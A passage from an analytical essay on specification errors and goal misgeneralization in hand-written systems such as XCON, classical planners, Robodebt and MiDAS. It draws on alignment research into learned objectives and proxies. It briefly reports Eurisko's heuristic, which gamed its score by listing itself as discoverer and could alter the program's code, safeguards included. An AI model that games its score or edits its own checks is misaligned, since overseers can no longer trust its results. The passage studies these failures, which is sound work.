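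The report forms extended the same method to the plants. Mongirdas told the program's maintainers about faulty and missing rules, and by the end of 1980 the reports had led to about 100 new rules. The new rules rarely interfered with existing ones. McDermott describes the reports as a way of testing XCON continuously, which he considers especially important while a program's knowledge is still far from adequate.

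*R1 And Beyond*, by Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, says that most of the people who took over XCON at Digital were engineers without expertise in AI, and that none of them knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon to learn the work. Polit says the program Digital received in 1980 could configure many orders but had to be extended and refined before anyone could depend on it.

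This way of adding rules works only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. XCON's mistakes were easier to notice than those of the hospital alerts that failed for years without anyone realizing, because a technician with a diagram and a set of parts will probably see that a necessary part is missing.

The corrections seem to have worked. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page, says XCON was 95 to 98 percent accurate by 1986, after 80,000 orders. If that is right, 2 to 5 percent of orders still contained errors. The figure also depends on what counts as a correct configuration, which the plants and XCON's designers had disagreed about.

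### The orders that should have stayed incomplete

In July 1980, a manager at a plant that used XCON mentioned that it was less helpful than it might be, because it added the missing parts whenever an order was incomplete. McDermott says the complaint came as "something of a shock", because this ability was one of the main reasons for developing the program. In his conference paper that year, he had described finding and adding missing parts as a major part of its task.

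About 20 percent of the orders the plants received were incomplete. For these, a plant assembled what it could from the parts ordered and asked the customer whether to ship the remaining parts as spares or have Digital add what was missing. XCON's diagrams showed which orders were incomplete, but they included parts the customer had not ordered, so the plants could not use the diagrams to assemble these orders.

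The repair made XCON configure incomplete orders twice. For a hypothetical order that includes a printer but not the controller it needs, XCON first adds a controller, configures the whole system, and records that the printer required the addition. It then marks the printer as a part to leave out and configures the order again. The second set of diagrams shows a computer that the plant can build from the parts on the order, and the record from the first pass shows what to ask the customer about. The change took about 50 rules and less than a month of one person's work. Because a fifth of the orders now ran twice, the average computing time per order rose from about four minutes to five.

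XCON was still competent on these orders. It found the missing parts, which takes detailed knowledge of the components, and arranged them correctly with the rest of the order. It could also have produced what the plants needed, since even before the complaint it could leave out any parts a user had marked. The new rules mostly used existing abilities differently. This was not a capability failure, because such a small repair passes the quick-tuning test much more convincingly than adding a rule about cholera to MYCIN would have.

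The fault was in the target, which XCON's designers had written themselves, so this was a specification error. It was slightly unusual because McDermott had written down what he and his sponsors at Digital wanted at the time. They hadn't realized that the plants wanted something else. The target was still useful for several of Digital's field offices, which were starting to run XCON on the day a customer placed an order. This could be six to nine months before assembly, so a completed order told the office early on what the customer had forgotten.

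XCON's behaviour also looks more like the pursuit of a goal than MYCIN's advice on cholera does. On hundreds of different orders, it added cabinets, controllers and power supplies, replaced parts that needed the wrong voltage, and tried several arrangements of the unibus modules. "XCON completes orders" predicts this behaviour better than any short list of steps. Completing orders was XCON's goal by the standard of Shah and colleagues, who ask only that a system perform the corresponding task well. In the regulator example, however, the version with only P1 and P2 installs the supply and moves on, whereas a system that aimed at completeness would have some reason to look for gaps. The goal therefore describes what XCON did where its rules were adequate, but we need the routine it followed to explain why it stopped elsewhere.

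Even if XCON had a goal in this sense, its unwanted completions were not goal misgeneralization, because XCON had not learned the goal from training cases and no change in conditions had separated a proxy from the intended result. It had treated incomplete orders this way since the plant began using it. But the case shows that hand-written rules can competently produce a result their users don't want.

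This fault fits none of the five causes of problem reports. The component descriptions were correct, the rules worked as intended, and nobody had entered the wrong data. Someone sorting the complaint by that list might well have concluded that the manager was confused. The fault could also leave the accuracy figure unchanged if the experts who judged the configurations shared the designers' view that a good configuration is a complete one.

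### A room with no end

XCON's early floor plans also didn't suit the customer, but for a different reason. The program laid out the cabinets and other free-standing equipment in a straight line, as if the room were indefinitely long. Because it didn't account for the walls and doors of a real room, it couldn't work out exactly how long some of the cables needed to be.

The damage was limited because technicians bolted the cabinets together and devices that shared a controller had to stand close to each other whatever the room's layout. According to McDermott, the only lengths XCON couldn't determine were for cables from a controller to its first device. For these, it estimated distances from its imaginary line and used the longest suitable cable on the order. In the sample order from December 1979, XCON connected a controller to the first disk drive with a 25-foot cable and printed its estimate,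 more than 36 feet, beside it.

McDermott knew about the assumption and made it because the plants didn't have the information about the customer's room needed to plan a floor. Once Digital planned to move XCON into sales offices, where the user would know the customer's site, two of his colleagues spent about three months on a better version. It took about 100 new rules and required the user to describe the room.

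This was a capability failure. The intended goal was a layout and a set of cables that fit the customer's room, and no rearrangement of XCON's existing knowledge could have produced them. XCON also lacked the abilities it needed for "project orders", in which a customer bought many nearly identical computers for a particular purpose. Its rules were written for typical use, and it couldn't follow the special guidelines that a group at Digital wrote for these customers until McDermott's team added about 100 rules.

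In both cases the assumption was built into XCON's rules, as was the preference for complete orders. But fixing the problems with floor plans and project orders meant adding knowledge and information that XCON had never had, while fixing the unwanted completions mostly meant changing what it did with the knowledge and information it already had.

### A program that would always make mistakes

By the time McDermott published his history of XCON in 1981, the program had many supporters at Digital, but he worried that they still didn't understand what they were supporting. He had told them repeatedly that it would need a long apprenticeship and that it would still make occasional mistakes after it became an expert. They had accepted the need for an apprenticeship, but he suspected they had not accepted that the mistakes would continue.

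McDermott thought the trouble was that people at Digital regarded XCON as a program. A finished program has no bugs by definition, he argued, but "when experts are finished ... they're dead." XCON's task also kept changing, as Digital introduced new components and asked for abilities that nobody had planned. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that about half of XCON's rules still changed every year. McDermott wasn't sure that Digital, or any large company, would be "emotionally prepared" to give significant responsibility to programs it knew to be fallible.

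## Hand-written systems that pursued a wrong target effectively

XCON's unwanted completions count against the claim that hand-written systems fail incoherently, but they are a mild case. XCON followed routines that people had written for each subtask, and the harm was a set of diagrams that a plant couldn't use. Better counterexamples would be systems that reach a wrong result by finding their own way around obstacles, or that do serious damage. Programs that search for ways to reach a goal are a natural place to look for the first kind. The clearest records of the second kind come from governments that applied simple automated rules to very large numbers of people.

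### How a classical planner works

A classical planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. People write the goal and a description of each available action by hand. XCON's rules specified what to do at each point, whereas a planner's action descriptions specify only what each action requires and changes. The planner chooses which actions to use and in what order.

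Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, give the standard definitions. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, so a planner with n facts can distinguish 2ⁿ states. Each action has a list of facts it needs, a list it makes true and a list it makes false. If a state contains everything the action needs, then:

new state = (old state − facts the action makes false) + facts the action makes true

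The goal is also a list of facts, and a state passes the goal test if it contains all of them, whatever else is true. A plan is any sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state that passes. If all actions are weighted equally, the best plan is the shortest.

The simplest way to find the shortest plan is to try every possible first action, then every action that could follow each one, and so on until some state passes the test. Practical planners use more efficient search methods. They can produce plans with thousands of actions for problems described by hundreds of facts, according to *SmartPM* (2018), a thesis on automatically adapting processes while they run.

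### A planner whose goal is "no bacteria present"

A hospital planning program might have the goal "no bacteria present" and five possible actions. One action uses an autoclave, a chamber that sterilizes surgical instruments with pressurized steam. The person who described this action was thinking only of instruments and didn't specify that the object inside must be one.

| Action | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
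|---|---|---|---|
| Take a culture | Bacteria present | Organism identified | |
| Fetch the drug | Organism identified | Drug at hand | |
| Give the drug | Bacteria present, drug at hand | No bacteria present | Bacteria present, drug at hand |
| Unlock the autoclave | | Autoclave open | |
| Sterilize | Bacteria present, autoclave open | No bacteria present | Bacteria present |

A patient has an infection, so the starting state contains only "bacteria present", and the goal is "no bacteria present". The planner can take a culture or unlock the autoclave, but neither action reaches the goal. It then tries each possible second step. After taking a culture, it can fetch the drug or unlock the autoclave, but neither removes the bacteria. After unlocking the autoclave, it can sterilize the patient, which achieves the goal, so the planner stops and returns those two steps as its plan.

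The plan is valid and shorter than the proper treatment, which takes three steps. It also kills the patient, but the final state doesn't include the death because the planner has no fact for whether the patient is alive.

MYCIN's advice on cholera also ignored death, but that was only an omission. The planner combined two actions that nobody had thought of combining, and it got past a locked door without a rule for locked doors. If the key were in a drawer, and someone had described opening drawers and taking keys, the planner would add those steps too. We would expect this behaviour from a system that pursues a goal, but not from one that follows a fixed routine.

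The obvious repair is to add "patient alive" to the goal. But this works only if someone also writes that sterilizing makes "patient alive" false. If the fact is true at the start, there are four possibilities:

| Does sterilizing make "patient alive" false? | Is "patient alive" in the goal? | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Unlock, sterilize |
| No | Yes | Unlock, sterilize |
| Yes | No | Unlock, sterilize |
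| Yes | Yes | Take a culture, fetch the drug, give the drug |

When the goal includes survival but the action description doesn't mention death, the planner's model of the world is wrong, and it predicts that the patient will come out of the autoclave alive. If the description does mention death but survival isn't part of the goal, the planner correctly predicts that the patient will die, but the goal test doesn't check for it.

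The version of the planner with a correct model is the clearest case of competent pursuit of a wrong goal. Adding one fact to the goal makes it treat the patient properly, without any new medical knowledge. It easily passes the quick-tuning test of Shah and colleagues, whereas MYCIN needed new knowledge before it could advise on cholera.

A planner can still be brittle. *Planning for Contingencies*, a paper on making plans that allow for surprises, lists assumptions that classical planners make, including full knowledge of the starting conditions and no changes except those the planner causes. If a nurse locks the autoclave again after the planner has made its plan, the second step fails, and a simple planner has nothing else to try. It can get around only the obstacles that its model includes. A bad plan is therefore most dangerous when the model is wrong about something important but accurate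 about everything else, because the planner can then get around the other obstacles.

### Research on goals that leave something out

Mechergui and Sreedharan define a goal as misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves what the user wrote but not what the user wanted. The hospital goal meets this definition. Almost any incomplete goal does too, because the definition requires only that such a sequence exists, not that the planner would choose it.

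They trace the problem to a difference between what the user believes about the machine and what it can actually do. In their example, someone asks a household robot for tea and expects good tea, but the robot's easiest plan uses poor leaves from the bottom of a cupboard. Asking the user whether the goal is complete wouldn't help much, since people don't mention things they can't imagine being otherwise, such as that tea should contain water.

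Their solution is to get a plan from the user as well as a goal. The user suggests that the robot climb a ladder to reach the good leaves, although it can't climb. The robot simulates this plan in a model of what the user believes about the robot. The final state of the simulation must contain everything the user wants, along with accidental facts such as "the robot used the ladder". If the robot can reach a state containing all these facts some other way, it does so without asking. Otherwise, it asks about individual facts, starting with the questions likely to be most informative.

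Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 problems from five standard planning domains, including block stacking and delivery logistics. They removed one condition at random from each goal and simulated a user with mistaken beliefs about the actions. In 13 of the problems, the planner found a plan sure to satisfy the hidden goal without asking any questions. It avoided very few questions in block stacking, where one problem took an average of 6.4 out of a possible 7. No real people took part, and the method assumed access to an accurate record of the user's beliefs, which would be hard to get in practice.

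The method can recover a condition that the user forgot to state, but only if the planner has been given a way to represent it. Suppose the doctor in the hospital example suggests the proper treatment. If "patient alive" is one of the planner's facts and sterilizing makes it false, the doctor's final state includes "patient alive", so the planner rejects the autoclave even though the doctor forgot to ask for survival. If the planner has no such fact, the doctor's final state contains only "organism identified" and "no bacteria present". Taking a culture and *then* sterilizing the patient achieves both in three steps, as many as the proper treatment, so the method would accept either plan. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the user and robot share the same set of facts, though they think other methods could relax this assumption.

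A program can also pursue the wrong target when people write a score for it to maximize. Lenat's program Eurisko invented new rules of thumb, or heuristics, and scored them by how much they contributed. One heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat explains in his 1983 paper *EURISKO* that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. The heuristics could alter the program's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually blocked them from changing a small part of it.

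### Robodebt: a yearly income divided into fortnights

Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS did real harm, unlike the imaginary hospital planner and Eurisko's heuristic. Both were much simpler programs that applied a few rules and some arithmetic to government records. They were not classic expert systems, since they didn't try to capture a specialist's skill, but they are relevant here because people wrote their rules by hand.

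The Australian government used the Robodebt system from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid social security benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system divided the income on the tax records evenly among the fortnights under review, then compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. The parties called this even division "income averaging".

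If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who didn't provide enough information was deemed to owe a debt, according to Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment that approved the latest settlement.

Suppose a woman works for the first 13 fortnights of a year and earns $2,000 in each. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the other 13, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200 a fortnight. (The real rules were more complicated.)

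| | What happened while she was on benefits | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
| Correct benefit per fortnight | $600 | $600 − 0.5 × $800 = $200 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $400 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,200 |

She owes nothing, but the system calculates a debt of $5,200. If she sends in her payslips, the department can use her actual income instead. If she doesn't reply, perhaps because the letter went to an old address, the government treats the $5,200 as a real debt.

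Averaging would have given exactly the right answer if she had earned $1,000 every fortnight. Average income is a proxy for actual income that works for people with steady jobs. But people on benefits are especially unlikely to have steady jobs, and according to the 2021 judgment, this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials responsible. The Australian researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, adds in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The rule therefore went wrong in ordinary cases and misjudged a large part of the people it was meant for.

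According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully asserted at least $1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly $4,100 each, and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and also used private debt collectors.

These figures measure debts without a proper legal basis, which is different from the number of wrong calculations. Someone who under-reported a steady wage, for example, would still have been overpaid. They don't show how many people owed nothing, so they give no error rate comparable to the one for MiDAS.

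The government agreed to withdraw the debts and refund the money. It also paid $112 million under a settlement in 2021. On 23 June 2026, the court replaced this with a new settlement that adds $475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments from mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The suffering included suicides, and the new settlement covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone pursued for a debt.

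### MiDAS: when silence meant fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software compared records and flagged a discrepancy, sent the person a questionnaire, and ran the answers through a "logic tree", a branching set of if-then rules, to reach a decision. It could then start collecting the money by intercepting tax refunds and taking part of the person's wages.

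The summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals ruling, gives two of the rules:

- If a person did not return the questionnaire, the finding was fraud.
- If a person chose certain multiple-choice answers, the finding was also fraud.

Like Robodebt, MiDAS averaged income. It divided a person's income for a quarter evenly among the weeks, a formula that an earlier ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, calls "income-spreading". If a man earned $9,100 in the first seven weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the remaining six, MiDAS would assign him $700 in each of the 13 weeks, and he would appear to have hidden $700 a week while claiming. If he then missed the questionnaire, the rules would treat him as guilty of fraud.

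Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which the records didn't show, so MiDAS's rules treated an unanswered letter as evidence of it. This was poor evidence, especially because MiDAS went back to cases from as early as 2007, according to Government Technology, and many of those people had presumably moved.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases in which people had not appealed. The final figures come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

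| How the agency had decided the case | Fraud findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Another 4,955 cases had gone through appeals, bringing the total to 67,739 fraud findings against 49,910 people. The agency began to refund more than $20.8 million. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) had earlier reported that 93 percent of the findings were wrong, but that figure came from only the first cases the state had reviewed.

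The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency says that in most reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement, and 72 percent of those reversals came from averaging wages over a quarter. The agency reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often didn't do, so a few of the reversed findings may have been correct.

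### Did the competence belong to the institution?

The software in these schemes arguably wasn't competent at all. Robodebt's program divided and subtracted, while people chose the formula, gave the results legal force, hired the debt collectors and kept the scheme going. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. In that time the government also disregarded tribunal decisions and legal advice. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission as calling the scheme a "costly failure of public administration", which is difficult to read as a judgment of the software.

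The objection is right that Robodebt's software did not pursue a goal. The software only averaged people's income, compared the average with what they had reported, and raised a debt if nobody explained the difference. It could not look for another route if the first was blocked. The department had other routes, such as taking a tax refund from someone who wouldn't pay. If anything in the scheme pursued a goal, it was the government using the software.

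But before Robodebt, the department used averaging "relatively seldom", and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to an official report quoted in the Law Society Journal. Automation allowed the department to apply it to hundreds of thousands of people without first checking whether it suited their circumstances. An official who averaged a casual worker's income by hand might have noticed that she had only worked until December.

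Michigan offers a rough comparison, because the same agency made decisions with and without investigators under the same law. The review reversed 85 percent of the findings the computer made alone and 44 percent of those in which an investigator took part. Something must have led the agency to refer only some cases to investigators, so the two groups may have differed, and we can't attribute the whole gap to human judgment.

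Involving staff added little protection against a bad rule when they had to follow it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) found that even where MiDAS had not decided a case entirely by itself, the agency had applied the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud if the person didn't reply.

### What makes a wrong target effective

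Search lets a planner combine actions in ways that nobody wrote down and reach the same result when the usual way is blocked. The planner needs a stated goal so that it can test when to stop searching. The more possibilities the search covers, the more likely it is to include a plan that passes this test in a way the programmer would have ruled out.

Neither property does damage unless the system has power to act. The hospital planner is harmless if it prints its plan for a doctor, who will reject it. It becomes dangerous if it controls the equipment, or if its plans are so long that nobody checks them. Robodebt and MiDAS had this power because governments treated their output as a debt or a finding of fraud unless the person objected. They also handled so many cases that an error in one rule affected tens or hundreds of thousands of people before anyone corrected it.

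Power and scale can therefore make a system effective at achieving a wrong target even without search. Averaging an income takes little competence, but the government used it to collect hundreds of millions of dollars it had no legal right to. This case is weaker evidence than the planner that hand-written systems can *pursue* a wrong goal, but stronger evidence that they can do orderly, sustained harm. The claim that they fail incoherently is false in both senses, though the real cases demonstrate only the harm. The example of resourceful pursuit is a toy that depends on someone having connected a planner to dangerous equipment.

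All of these failures are specification errors rather than goal misgeneralization, because people wrote the faulty objective or rule and the systems followed it correctly. The hospital planner, Robodebt and MiDAS did not involve any learning. Eurisko comes closest to an exception because the program produced the heuristic itself, but the heuristic did extremely well on the score Lenat had written, like the boat that went round in circles collecting points.

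It is less clear what the people responsible for Robodebt wanted. The judge in 2021 found little evidence that ministers and senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. Justice Beach, who had the royal commission's new evidence, wrote in 2026 that the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017. If some officials by then cared more about recovering money than about whether people owed it, the software was doing what they wanted, and fixing its formula would not have changed their goal.

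## Whether writing rules by hand removes goal misgeneralization

The failures at Digital and in Michigan were specification errors because people had written the rules. This suggests a short argument that hand-written systems are immune to goal misgeneralization:

1. Goal misgeneralization arises only when training selects one program from several that agree on the training cases but differ elsewhere.
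2. Nobody selects hand-written rules in this way.
3. So hand-written rules cannot misgeneralize a goal.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. One could also make it true by definition, since Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only for learned systems, but that wouldn't make a system safer. If people choose rules in much the same way that training selects a program, the rules can go wrong for the same reason.

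A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model to plan and act, and it stores its goals as readable text. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that this design helps to resolve goal misgeneralization because people can write the goal directly into the agent. Their claim is more modest than the argument above. It covers only part of the system, since the language model that interprets the written goal is still a product of training.

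### Learned goals in readable form

Most of the known examples of goal misgeneralization involve neural networks, but the cause is more general. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, includes a lemma showing that ambiguity in training is enough to create the risk. If the training situations don't distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, many training methods may produce an agent that pursues the different goal in new situations. The argument for hand-written rules also needs the converse, that the risk disappears without such training.

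The flight-booking assistant, for example, had no neural network. The two past choices of Alice's that Shah and colleagues gave it put only three distinct limits on its weights for cost (a), stops (b) and night flights (c):

3a ≥ b

c ≥ a + b

a + c ≥ b

Alice's own weights satisfy all three limits, and so do the weights that favour expensive night flights. If b is fixed at −5, its value in both sets, and a and c can each take any value from −5 to 5, just over half of the combinations satisfy the limits. In about 71 percent of those, a is positive, which means that the assistant prefers the more expensive of two otherwise identical flights. An assistant that chose at random among the combinations that satisfy the limits would therefore probably have the opposite of Alice's preference about price.

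The learned goal consists of three labelled numbers, which makes it easier to read than almost any expert system. It still misgeneralizes.

Machines can also learn if-then rules. *Knowledge Engineering* mentions Meta-DENDRAL, which derived rules from examples in mass spectrometry (a way of identifying molecules by breaking them up and measuring the fragments), and RX, which searched patient records for plausible associations. MYCIN's builders did not try such methods on MYCIN. Learned rules can look just like rules from an expert interview, even though a program chose them because they fitted the data.

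Shah and colleagues cite a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that was more likely to report the disease if an image came from a hospital with sicker patients. A rule-learning program with access to the same images and the hospitals' names might have written "if the X-ray comes from Hospital A, pneumonia is more likely". A doctor could read that rule and object to it, but the rule would still rely on a learned proxy. Any immunity to goal misgeneralization would therefore belong to rules that people write, not to rule-based systems in general.

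### Writing the search by hand

Designers can also write part of a system and train the rest. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers this as a way to control learned programs that themselves search for actions. Such a program has its own objective, which may differ from the training objective because training selects programs by their behaviour, not their objectives.

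In one example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends only on the lamp. A program that aims to press the button behaves exactly like one that aims to light the lamp. The delay before the reward is evidence that the lamp matters, but selecting programs by their behaviour doesn't use that evidence.

One remedy is to write the search procedure by hand and let the learned part supply only the objective. Learning a hidden search procedure with an objective nobody chose would then improve performance less during training. The designers can also write the objective themselves or train a model to predict the reward. If the reward arrives ten seconds after someone presses a button, for example, training would correct a model that predicted an immediate reward, even though pressing the button was the right action.

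But the model could still learn to predict a reward "ten seconds after the button" instead of "when the lamp is on", and the two predictions differ only once the bulb burns out. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, training data don't fully determine what a learned objective will be in new conditions. The flight assistant is a small example of the same arrangement. A programmer wrote the procedure that scores every flight and picks the one with the highest score, and the assistant learned only the weights, but it still learned the wrong goal.

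Writing code by hand rules out goal misgeneralization only if the code contains the goal that the system acts on. In a classical planner, people write both the search and the objective, so a wrong goal is a specification error. If people write only the reward, the agent still has to learn its goal from that reward. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes expects future AI systems to suffer from "literal genie" failures, in which an AI follows a specification literally and without common sense, because programmers write reward functions in code. He treats goal misgeneralization as a separate problem for these systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a single system can have both faults.

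### Knowledge engineering as selection

People who write rules by hand can still select them partly by how well they perform on the available cases. MYCIN's builders did this when they kept changing the rules until a substantial number of cases caused no problems.

Suppose that an invented drug leaves the body through the kidneys, and two experts each propose a pair of rules for the dose:

- **Kidney rules:** if the patient's kidneys work poorly, give half the dose; otherwise give the full dose.
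- **Age rules:** if the patient is over 75, give half the dose; otherwise give the full dose.

| Patient | Kidneys | Right dose | Kidney rules | Age rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test case, aged 34 | Normal | Full | Full | Full |
| Test case, aged 52 | Normal | Full | Full | Full |
| Test case, aged 79 | Poor | Half | Half | Half |
| Test case, aged 83 | Poor | Half | Half | Half |
| Later patient, aged 40 | Poor | Half | Half | Full |
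| Later patient, aged 80 | Normal | Full | Full | Half |

Both pairs of rules are right about all four test cases, so the results give the knowledge engineer no reason to prefer either. If she chooses the age rules, the program will later give a 40-year-old with bad kidneys twice the correct dose.

The engineer could have avoided this by testing a patient for whom the rules conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a similar idea to trained agents. The method chooses training situations by "regret", the gap between the best possible score in a situation and the agent's score. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret in situations where the proxy leads it away from the true goal, so it gets more training there. Choosing the situations with the lowest scores instead can fail, because in some situations no agent could score well. Similarly, a hospital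 that tested its dosing rules only on the patients who did worst would include many whom no dose could have saved.

The method can only choose among situations that the designers' software can generate, though.

As another remedy, Shah and colleagues discuss keeping all the programs that fit the training data and consulting a person whenever the programs disagree. A hospital that kept both pairs of rules would have to decide on the 40-year-old's dose itself. But a system that requires unanimous agreement may need human input too often to be useful.

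An expert's habits may have gone through a similar selection before anyone writes them down. Doctors learn partly from cases, and a habit that has worked on every patient so far can depend on a proxy. The expert who proposed the age rules may have spent thirty years halving doses for elderly patients with good results.

Hubinger and colleagues explain that proxies are attractive because they save work. A system that pursues a reliable proxy needn't calculate each time what would serve the real objective. People, for example, look for food and avoid pain without working out how this affects the number of their descendants. MYCIN's rule against tetracycline for young children saved similar work, but MYCIN did not represent the aim behind the rule.

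Hand-written rules can therefore contain a proxy when people select them by how well they perform on cases. This isn't yet misgeneralization of a *goal*, because the age rules are a fixed routine. For goal misgeneralization, the proxy would have to be something that the system competently pursues.

An engineer who writes a planner's goal by hand could still make an error that resembles goal misgeneralization. Suppose she tests two goals, "no bacteria present" and "no bacteria present and patient alive", on a ward that has no autoclave. Both produce the same sensible treatment plans, so she keeps the shorter one. When the hospital later connects the planner to an autoclave, it competently pursues that goal, even if the plan kills the patient. We would still call this a specification error because she wrote the goal, but she chose it because it worked in the test cases, which is almost the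 same way that goal misgeneralization happens.

### What a stated reason adds

A defender of hand-written rules can reply that this selection is much weaker than training. An engineer compares a few rules, each proposed for a reason, while a learning program may search a huge number of candidates for whatever scores well.

If a yes-or-no decision depends on ten yes-or-no facts about a patient, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of facts. A program could answer yes or no to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible programs. Fifty different test cases settle fifty of the answers, which leaves 2⁹⁷⁴ programs that pass every test. Training has to select among these through its inductive bias, but an engineer writing rules by hand never considers most of them.

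An expert's reasons also add information that the cases lack. If the expert explains that the drug leaves the body through the kidneys, the engineer can reject the age rules even though they pass all the tests. Similarly, a programmer who writes "light the lamp" specifies that the goal is the lamp rather than the button, which selection by behaviour could not do.

MYCIN's builders sometimes gave more weight to the reason for a rule than to its results. *Knowledge Engineering* describes a small program that counted how often each rule succeeded. Some rules never did, although the engine tried them many times. Some of these had mistakes in their conditions that needed correcting. Others covered very unusual circumstances that didn't occur in the test cases, and the builders left these unchanged because they contained much of the experts' knowledge. A method that selected rules only by their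 success counts would have had no basis for keeping them.

This reply depends on people having good reasons for their rules, and the physicians Clancey asked often couldn't give any for the rules they followed. A maintainer who keeps adding conditions until the complaints stop, without asking why each one helps, is again selecting by results. At Digital, McDermott reduced this risk when repairing rules by asking an expert how to recognize each new situation.

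People do sometimes select hand-written rules by their results, contrary to the premise. But when people understand why they are writing a rule, they are much less likely than a learning program to settle on an accidental proxy.

### What reading the rules can reveal

People can also read hand-written rules. Shah and colleagues hope that tools for examining neural networks will let researchers select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. A reader of hand-written rules can start checking the reasons without waiting for such tools. For example, someone who sees "over 75" in a dosing rule can ask why age should affect the dose.

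Software can help with the reading. Preece and Shinghal (1994), in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, describe four kinds of anomaly that a program can look for in a set of rules:

- **Redundancy:** removing a rule would make no difference to the conclusions.
- **Ambivalence:** the rules can lead to conclusions that can't all be true.
- **Circularity:** a conclusion depends on itself.
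- **Deficiency:** some possible combination of inputs leads to no output.

A checking program called COVER often found anomalies when run on five expert systems that their developers had already tested and delivered, and many of these anomalies pointed to real errors. In a NASA system for diagnosing faults, one rule could never apply because it required an impossible combination of equipment settings. The rule's author had written "off" instead of "on".

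Some of the problems involved several rules. DISPLAN, a planning system for Britain's health service, arranged extra help with a patient's mobility only if no service was already providing it. But to find out whether a service was already providing it, the system had to check whether it was going to arrange the extra help. Three rules formed this circle, and Preece and Shinghal remark that it wasn't obvious from reading them.

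A full check has to follow every chain of rules. The number of paths is roughly bᵈ, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of four rules give 81 paths and chains of ten give 59,049. In the worst case, a full check is impractical. It was feasible for the five systems because their chains were short, although checking one of them took hours. The method also applies only to rules without numerical certainties, so it would not have worked on MYCIN's unmodified rules.

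None of these checks compares the rules with what the people who wrote them wanted. Preece and Shinghal call anomalies symptoms of probable errors, but a wrong aim may produce none. The age rules would pass because they are consistent with each other and give every patient a dose. If someone put them in the same knowledge base as the kidney rules and declared that a dose can't be both full and half, COVER could find the conflict about the 40-year-old before any such patient arrived, but it couldn't determine which rule was right. COVER also looks for gaps only among declared inputs, so this kind of check couldn't have found that MYCIN had no concept of dehydration.

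Reading each rule separately doesn't show what the rules will do together, either. A system with 5,000 rules has about 12.5 million pairs of rules and 21 billion sets of three. Most of these combinations don't matter, but no author could check them all to find the ones that do. Rules that each look sensible could produce an unwanted result together, as the planner's actions did when it put a patient in the autoclave. In principle, they could even make the system competently pursue a goal that nobody wrote, though the recorded failures of MYCIN and XCON include no clear example.

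Even so, hand-written rules may leave a more manageable kind of problem. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reserve "misalignment" for harm that an AI system causes knowingly, in a very broad sense of that term. They call other harmful outputs "mistakes" and expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce them drastically. An overdose from the age rules would presumably be a mistake, since nothing in the program represents what its designers intended. But testing would prevent it only if the test cases included a patient for whom the rules recommend too high a dose.

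### Rules written by language models

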